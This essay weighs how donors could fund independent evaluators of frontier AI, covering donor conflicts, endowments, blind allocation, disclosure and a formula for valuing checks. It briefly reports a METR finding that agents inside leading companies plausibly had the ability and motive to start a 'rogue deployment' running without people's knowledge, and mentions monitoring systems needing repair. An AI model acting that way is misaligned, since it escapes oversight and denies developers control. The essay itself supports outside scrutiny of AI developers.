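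The number of donors can be a misleading measure of an evaluator's independence. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund support both METR and Epoch, Coefficient supports both AVERI and Epoch, and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, has given to both METR and AVERI. If an evaluator's ten donors all owned Anthropic shares, a report that damaged Anthropic could shrink all ten gifts. A donor from outside AI safety, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, which has given money to METR, adds more independence than another from inside it.

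Endowments address the fear of losing the next grant. According to the essay, Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9 million. Charities often record all of a multi-year grant in its first year, so the drop in funding may have been smaller than it looks. Redwood could carry on because it had savings, and the remaining $6.5 million would have covered a little over two more years at its 2024 spending rate.

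A permanent endowment is expensive. An evaluator that can safely spend 4 per cent of its endowment each year needs $250 million to spend $10 million a year. The endowment should hold few AI shares, or the evaluator will replace its donor's financial stake in AI companies with its own. An endowment would also keep a bad evaluator going, so donors might prefer to guarantee five or ten years of funding and then review its work.

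Under blind allocation, donors would pay into a pool, and an administrator would choose the evaluators without telling them whose money they had received. This weakens the link between a particular donor and a particular finding, because donors could not reward a favorable report and evaluators would not know whom to please. It works badly if one person supplies nearly all the money, because everyone will guess the source. It can also conflict with disclosure, since readers need to know who the donors are. To address this, the administrator could publish a list of all donors without saying which evaluators each one funded.

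Disclosure is the easiest remedy and the one universities rely on. MIT (2017) tells its researchers to disclose whenever they are in doubt, and officials then manage the conflict. If an evaluator only publishes its ties, readers know to be careful but not how much to discount the result. Confidentiality can also prevent disclosure. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers. An evaluator secretly negotiating access to one company's models while reviewing a competitor might be unable to disclose the conflict in time.

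Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods. An evaluator who had to wait a year before joining Anthropic, for example, would have less to gain from writing a lenient report about the company. Evaluators could still have friends there or own its shares, so evaluation organizations also need a rule like Apollo's that keeps people with a financial interest from working on the evaluation. To avoid slowing their hiring, these organizations could let former employees of AI companies join immediately but bar them from evaluating their old company for a year or two.

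None of these measures helps much with shared beliefs. A donor could instead pay two evaluators who disagree about AI risk to agree on a method and on what would count as a dangerous result before either sees the model. They might still interpret the result differently, but neither could change the test afterwards to get the answer they expected.

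## How a funder could choose which checks to pay for

Paying two rival evaluators to test every model would double the bill, and few donors could afford that for more than a handful of claims. Donors need a way to decide which checks to fund and whether the field can use more money well.

### Money, staff and access

The $71 million that METR's donors committed in six months of 2026 is not quite comparable with the $13.6 million METR received in 2024. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with RAND to test models for dangerous abilities. The money came from a group of large donors, the Audacious Project, housed at the conference organisation TED. METR's share was about $17 million, which is more than the $13.6 million it recorded for the whole year, so METR apparently counted part of the grant later.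 The $71 million may also cover several years.

The $71 million is still a lot of money for a small organisation. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its three main lines of work (measuring abilities, assessing risks and studying how to monitor models) could use about $5 million in 2026. At that rate, $71 million would pay for all three for more than four and a half years, though METR has since taken on larger projects.

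Before METR announced those commitments, Beth Barnes said that its problem was finding talent, not money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR then had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. In the older fundraising post *FYI*, Barnes also called hiring the main constraint, but said that fundraising limited METR to some degree. Money probably limits it less now. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and even 50 people on the top advertised salary would cost only about $25 million a year.

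Other evaluators may be much poorer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that across the whole field, "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money". Brundage names AVERI's donors but not its budget, and says it could hire more people with more donations. Coefficient Giving's total spending on evaluations is also unclear. It has given Epoch AI about $47.8 million, but that sum is a poor measure of spending on checks because Epoch also studies subjects such as the growth of data centres.

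Access separately limits what a grant can achieve. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy said that outside evaluators already faced significant restrictions and that tighter security would make access harder. A grant can pay for secure equipment or for research on safer ways to share data, but the developer still decides whom to let in. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, the security specialist who doubted that six people could audit Anthropic, said the real test is whether the company admits more evaluators as its models improve.

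At present, the limit seems to be staff at METR, permission at groups like SecureBio, and money at some newer organisations. A donor could ask each applicant what it would do with another $1 million that it cannot do now. If the applicant would hire someone from another evaluator, the field would gain little. Training a microbiologist or a security engineer who has never tested an AI model would add more, although the benefit might take a year or two to appear.

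### A formula for the value of a check

A simple formula can help a donor compare grants:

**Value = F × D × A × H × (1 − P)**

F is the chance that the claim is false, and D is the chance that the check would detect a false claim. A is the chance that someone then acts on the finding, and H is the harm that the action avoids. P is the chance that somebody else would have paid for an equally credible check. The factors F, D, A, H and (1 − P) are multiplied together, so a check is worthless if any one of them is zero.

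METR's autumn work at Anthropic shows how hard these factors are to estimate. Anthropic has set a warning threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to have taken serious steps by then to protect its models from theft and monitor its own AI development. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

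METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the line. F is meant to be the chance that a claim is false, yet after eleven weeks of work METR still could not say for certain whether this claim was false. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies generally do not make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. If a donor cannot say what result would show that a claim is false, it is too early to pay for a check of that claim.

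D depends on the evaluator's access and skill, and on how good the available methods are. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause of Anthropic's faster progress, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. But much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. A donor should therefore expect D to fall over time unless someone pays for better tests.

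A is easy to overestimate. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish responded to METR's report by promising to publish the company's own analysis and take new steps on safety and security. Those steps count towards the value of METR's work only if Anthropic would not have taken them otherwise. The report's effect on experts' forecasts isn't yet action, though it might lead to action later.

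H covers only the harm that the action would prevent, which is usually much less than everything that could go wrong. The donor can measure it in any unit, as long as it is the same for every grant. P requires a judgement about credibility as well as money. If METR had been unavailable, Anthropic could have paid Accenture to look at the same data, and a donor would have to decide whether readers should trust Accenture's result as much as METR's.

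### Two grants compared

Suppose a donor has two proposals. One would measure how reliably a commercial coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software by itself, does its work. The other would look for misbehaviour by a model that a developer uses internally. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives some basis for the second. It says that agents inside leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. The inputs below are guesses, chosen to show how the formula works.

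| | Coding agent | Internal model, findings published | Internal model, findings secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is false (F) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Check detects it (D) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Someone acts (A) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Harm avoided (H) | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Nobody else would have paid (1 − P) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Value | 1.8 | 12.6 | 2.1 |

The coding check is more likely to find a fault and to lead to a fix, but customers would probably pay for it themselves. The internal check is worth seven times as much because the possible harm is larger and few others would pay. Most of this advantage disappears if the evaluator cannot publish. The donor should read the publication agreement before approving the grant, and could make part of the money conditional on the evaluator being allowed to publish.

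The internal check would also cost more. If the coding check costs $300,000 and the internal one $2 million, they are worth about the same per million dollars (6 and 6.3 units, respectively). If the findings stay secret, the internal check is worth about 1 unit per million, and the donor should choose the coding check.

The formula leaves out the harm a mistaken clean result can cause. In the internal case, there is a 14 per cent chance that the claim is false and the check misses it (0.2 × 0.7). Suppose that in 5 per cent of those cases, managers rely on the clean result and drop a precaution that would have prevented the 1,000 units of harm. The expected loss is 0.14 × 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.7, or 4.9 units, which reduces the value of the published check from 12.6 to 7.7 and makes the secret check worth minus 2.8. A donor could therefore do harm by funding a secret check that the company cites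 as reassurance.

The formula also leaves out some benefits, such as deterring developers from making false claims. The estimates are very uncertain too. If F, D and A for the internal check could each be half or double the figures in the table, its value could be anywhere from 1.6 to about 101. A small difference between two such values is therefore a poor basis for ranking grants. The calculation is more useful for finding the factor that would change the decision, so that the donor can investigate it before paying.

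### What each side would change in the table

People who want payers with no stake in the result disagree with supporters of the market mainly about P. Both groups would probably agree on P for the coding agent, since its buyers lose money when it fails, but they would disagree about the internal model. If developers' payments to evaluators were likely to produce an equally credible check of that model, P might be 0.9 instead of 0.3, and the grant would be worth 1.8, the same as the coding check. People who distrust company-paid checks would keep P low even if the company had already signed a contract with an evaluator.

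Supporters of government institutes would assign a higher P to any risk that a capable institute already studies. They might also argue that an institute would do the check better, because officials with secret knowledge would detect more (a higher D) and a regulator could order a fix (a higher A). If a regulator's involvement raised A from 0.3 to 0.9, the internal check would be worth 37.8. A donor who believed this might achieve more by helping the regulator use a private evaluator's findings than by paying for another evaluation.

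Critics who expect checks to give false comfort would lower D and A, and would insist on subtracting the loss from mistaken clean results. Donors can partly test the critics' estimate of A by listing the recommendations in old reports and asking the company for evidence of what it changed. This would cost far less than a new evaluation. It would be harder to find out what the company would have changed anyway, but if it had rejected a recommendation before the check and adopted it afterwards, that would be fairly good evidence that the check led to the change.

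### Which kinds of work score well

Tests of dangerous abilities lose value as models improve, as LAB-Bench did. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked for tests hard enough that a high score would be compelling evidence of serious danger, with tasks that might take world-class experts days. Many older tests could only provide reassurance, when a model failed them. If an outdated test reduced D in the internal example from 0.3 to 0.1, the grant's value would fall from 12.6 to 4.2. Donors should budget for replacing tests and for keeping some questions private.

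Published scores can also increase competition between AI companies. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI companies fighting to outdo one another on METR's time-horizon chart. Regulators and the public can learn from such a chart, but a donor should weigh any extra competition it causes against that benefit.

Developers have good reason to pay for red-teaming before they release a product, so P is usually high for this work. A donor can look for work that developers have less reason to commission, such as retesting a weakness after a company says it has fixed it. For example, METR and Redwood have not verified OpenAI's repairs to its monitoring system and could test them. This should be fairly cheap because they already know where to look, though OpenAI would need to give them access again.

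Most reliability measurement is a poor use of donations for the same reason, except when a product's buyers do not suffer from its errors. For example, a government agency might buy a system to screen applications for disability benefits and save money each time it wrongly rejects someone. If P in the coding example were 0.3 instead of 0.8, the value would rise from 1.8 to 6.3.

Checks vary greatly in depth, as METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR's other review, of automated research, drew on eleven weeks of data and interviews. The two reviews covered different sections,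 so comparing them doesn't show how much the extra work helped detect problems.

A donor could combine the two approaches. If a quick reading costs $50,000 and a deep review costs $1 million, ten quick readings would cost half as much as one deep review. Evaluators could read ten companies' arguments, pick the company with the weakest evidence for an important claim, and give it the deep review. This only works if the weaknesses are visible on paper. A company with poor practices would pass the quick reading if it wrote a careful report.

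Standards are valuable mainly because they improve other people's checks. Suppose a standard required every safety claim to name the model version, the test conditions and the result that would disprove the claim. If this raised D from 0.3 to 0.4 for ten checks like the internal one, it would add 42 units. Even with a 10 per cent chance that companies adopted it, the expected gain would be 4.2 units. Brundage calls AEF-1, which some AVERI staff helped write, an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard" for audits. Cotra worries that the talk of verification has run ahead of the science. This is a good reason to be careful, since a detailed standard based on poor methods could make every auditor repeat the same mistake.

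Shared tools can also help many evaluators at once. AVERI's Sean McGregor has produced BenchRisk, a platform for judging the quality of benchmarks. An auditor could use it on a company's private tests and vouch for their quality without revealing the questions. No single evaluator has much reason to pay for a tool that all the others can use, so P is probably low. But a donor should check what already exists. Another general framework for running evaluations would add little, for example, because the British government's institute has already built Inspect, which is free and which Open Philanthropy encouraged applicants to use.

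### Checks compared with neglected research

The money could instead go to one of the areas that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect, such as the risks of AI systems that interact. Suppose a $1 million project has a 5 per cent chance of producing a useful safeguard, there is a 20 per cent chance that developers would adopt it, and it would then prevent 1,000 units of harm. If there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody else would fund the project, its expected value is 9 units, compared with 6.3 units per million dollars for the published internal check. If the chance of producing a useful safeguard is only 2 per cent, the project's expected value is 3.6 units, which is less than the check's.

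Nobody can reliably tell a 5 per cent chance of a research breakthrough from a 2 per cent one, so comparing expected benefits gives a funder little help in choosing between checks and research. A check of one model may be out of date within months, while a good safeguard from research could protect every later model. But research can take so long that developers have changed their methods by the time it finishes. The two kinds of work also depend on each other, because evaluators need methods that researchers have not yet invented, and researchers need evaluators to find out which problems occur inside companies.

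The best choice also depends on who the funder is. A commenter under METR's fundraising post argued that the Audacious Project grant showed METR could attract donors from outside the effective altruism movement, whose members try to give where it does the most good. The commenter thought individual donors might do better to support American 501(c)(4) nonprofits, because many foundations give only or mainly to 501(c)(3) charities. METR has raised far more since then, which strengthens this argument for small donors. A large foundation could still help METR by promising money for years when AI is less fashionable.

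Competition for staff also makes the comparison harder. If an evaluator and a research group would hire the same person, a grant to one deprives the other of that person's work, and the donor should subtract the value of that work. The formula omits this loss because it counts only money that somebody else would have spent.

### When to hand over

Donors should plan to stop funding a check once P becomes high. In the internal example, raising P from 0.3 to 0.8 cuts the value of the grant from 12.6 to 3.6. But they should stop only if the checks the new payer funds are equally credible. A market is the natural replacement where buyers bear the losses and choose the tester, as with coding agents. For risks to the general public, a compulsory levy could take over, provided the companies cannot choose the evaluators or block their reports. The state could take over where it has enough staff,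 can compel access and publishes at least a summary of its findings.

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has written that the company would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments. Neither this nor Anthropic's call for pooled or government funding includes a date when donors could stop paying for checks. Andrew Freedman of Fathom expects companies to find it "really difficult" to work out arrangements with evaluators on their own, but he told CNBC that such arrangements are worth having while the government's role is unclear. The Illinois audit law provides a firmer date, because from 2028 a donor would have no reason to pay for the audits it requires.

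A donor that hands over funding to a new payer could still pay for some checks. For a year, its own evaluator could test some of the same claims as the new payer's evaluator, using the same model versions. The donor would then learn, before withdrawing, whether the new evaluator missed serious faults much more often. After that, it could fund surprise repeats of a small sample of checks, like those the engineering colleges carried out in Gujarat. Repeating a fifth of the checks would cost roughly a fifth as much as doing them all, and the other evaluators would know that someone might recheck their work.

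A donor may also have to stop funding a check that is no longer useful. Brundage says AVERI wants its pilot audits to take the field "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100", and a donor can reasonably pay for a pilot too narrow to tell the public much. It should be less willing to fund a third or fourth pilot that narrow. If a developer still refuses to allow publication by then, and cites the evaluator's involvement as evidence of safety, the donor should stop paying for that work and publicly explain why.
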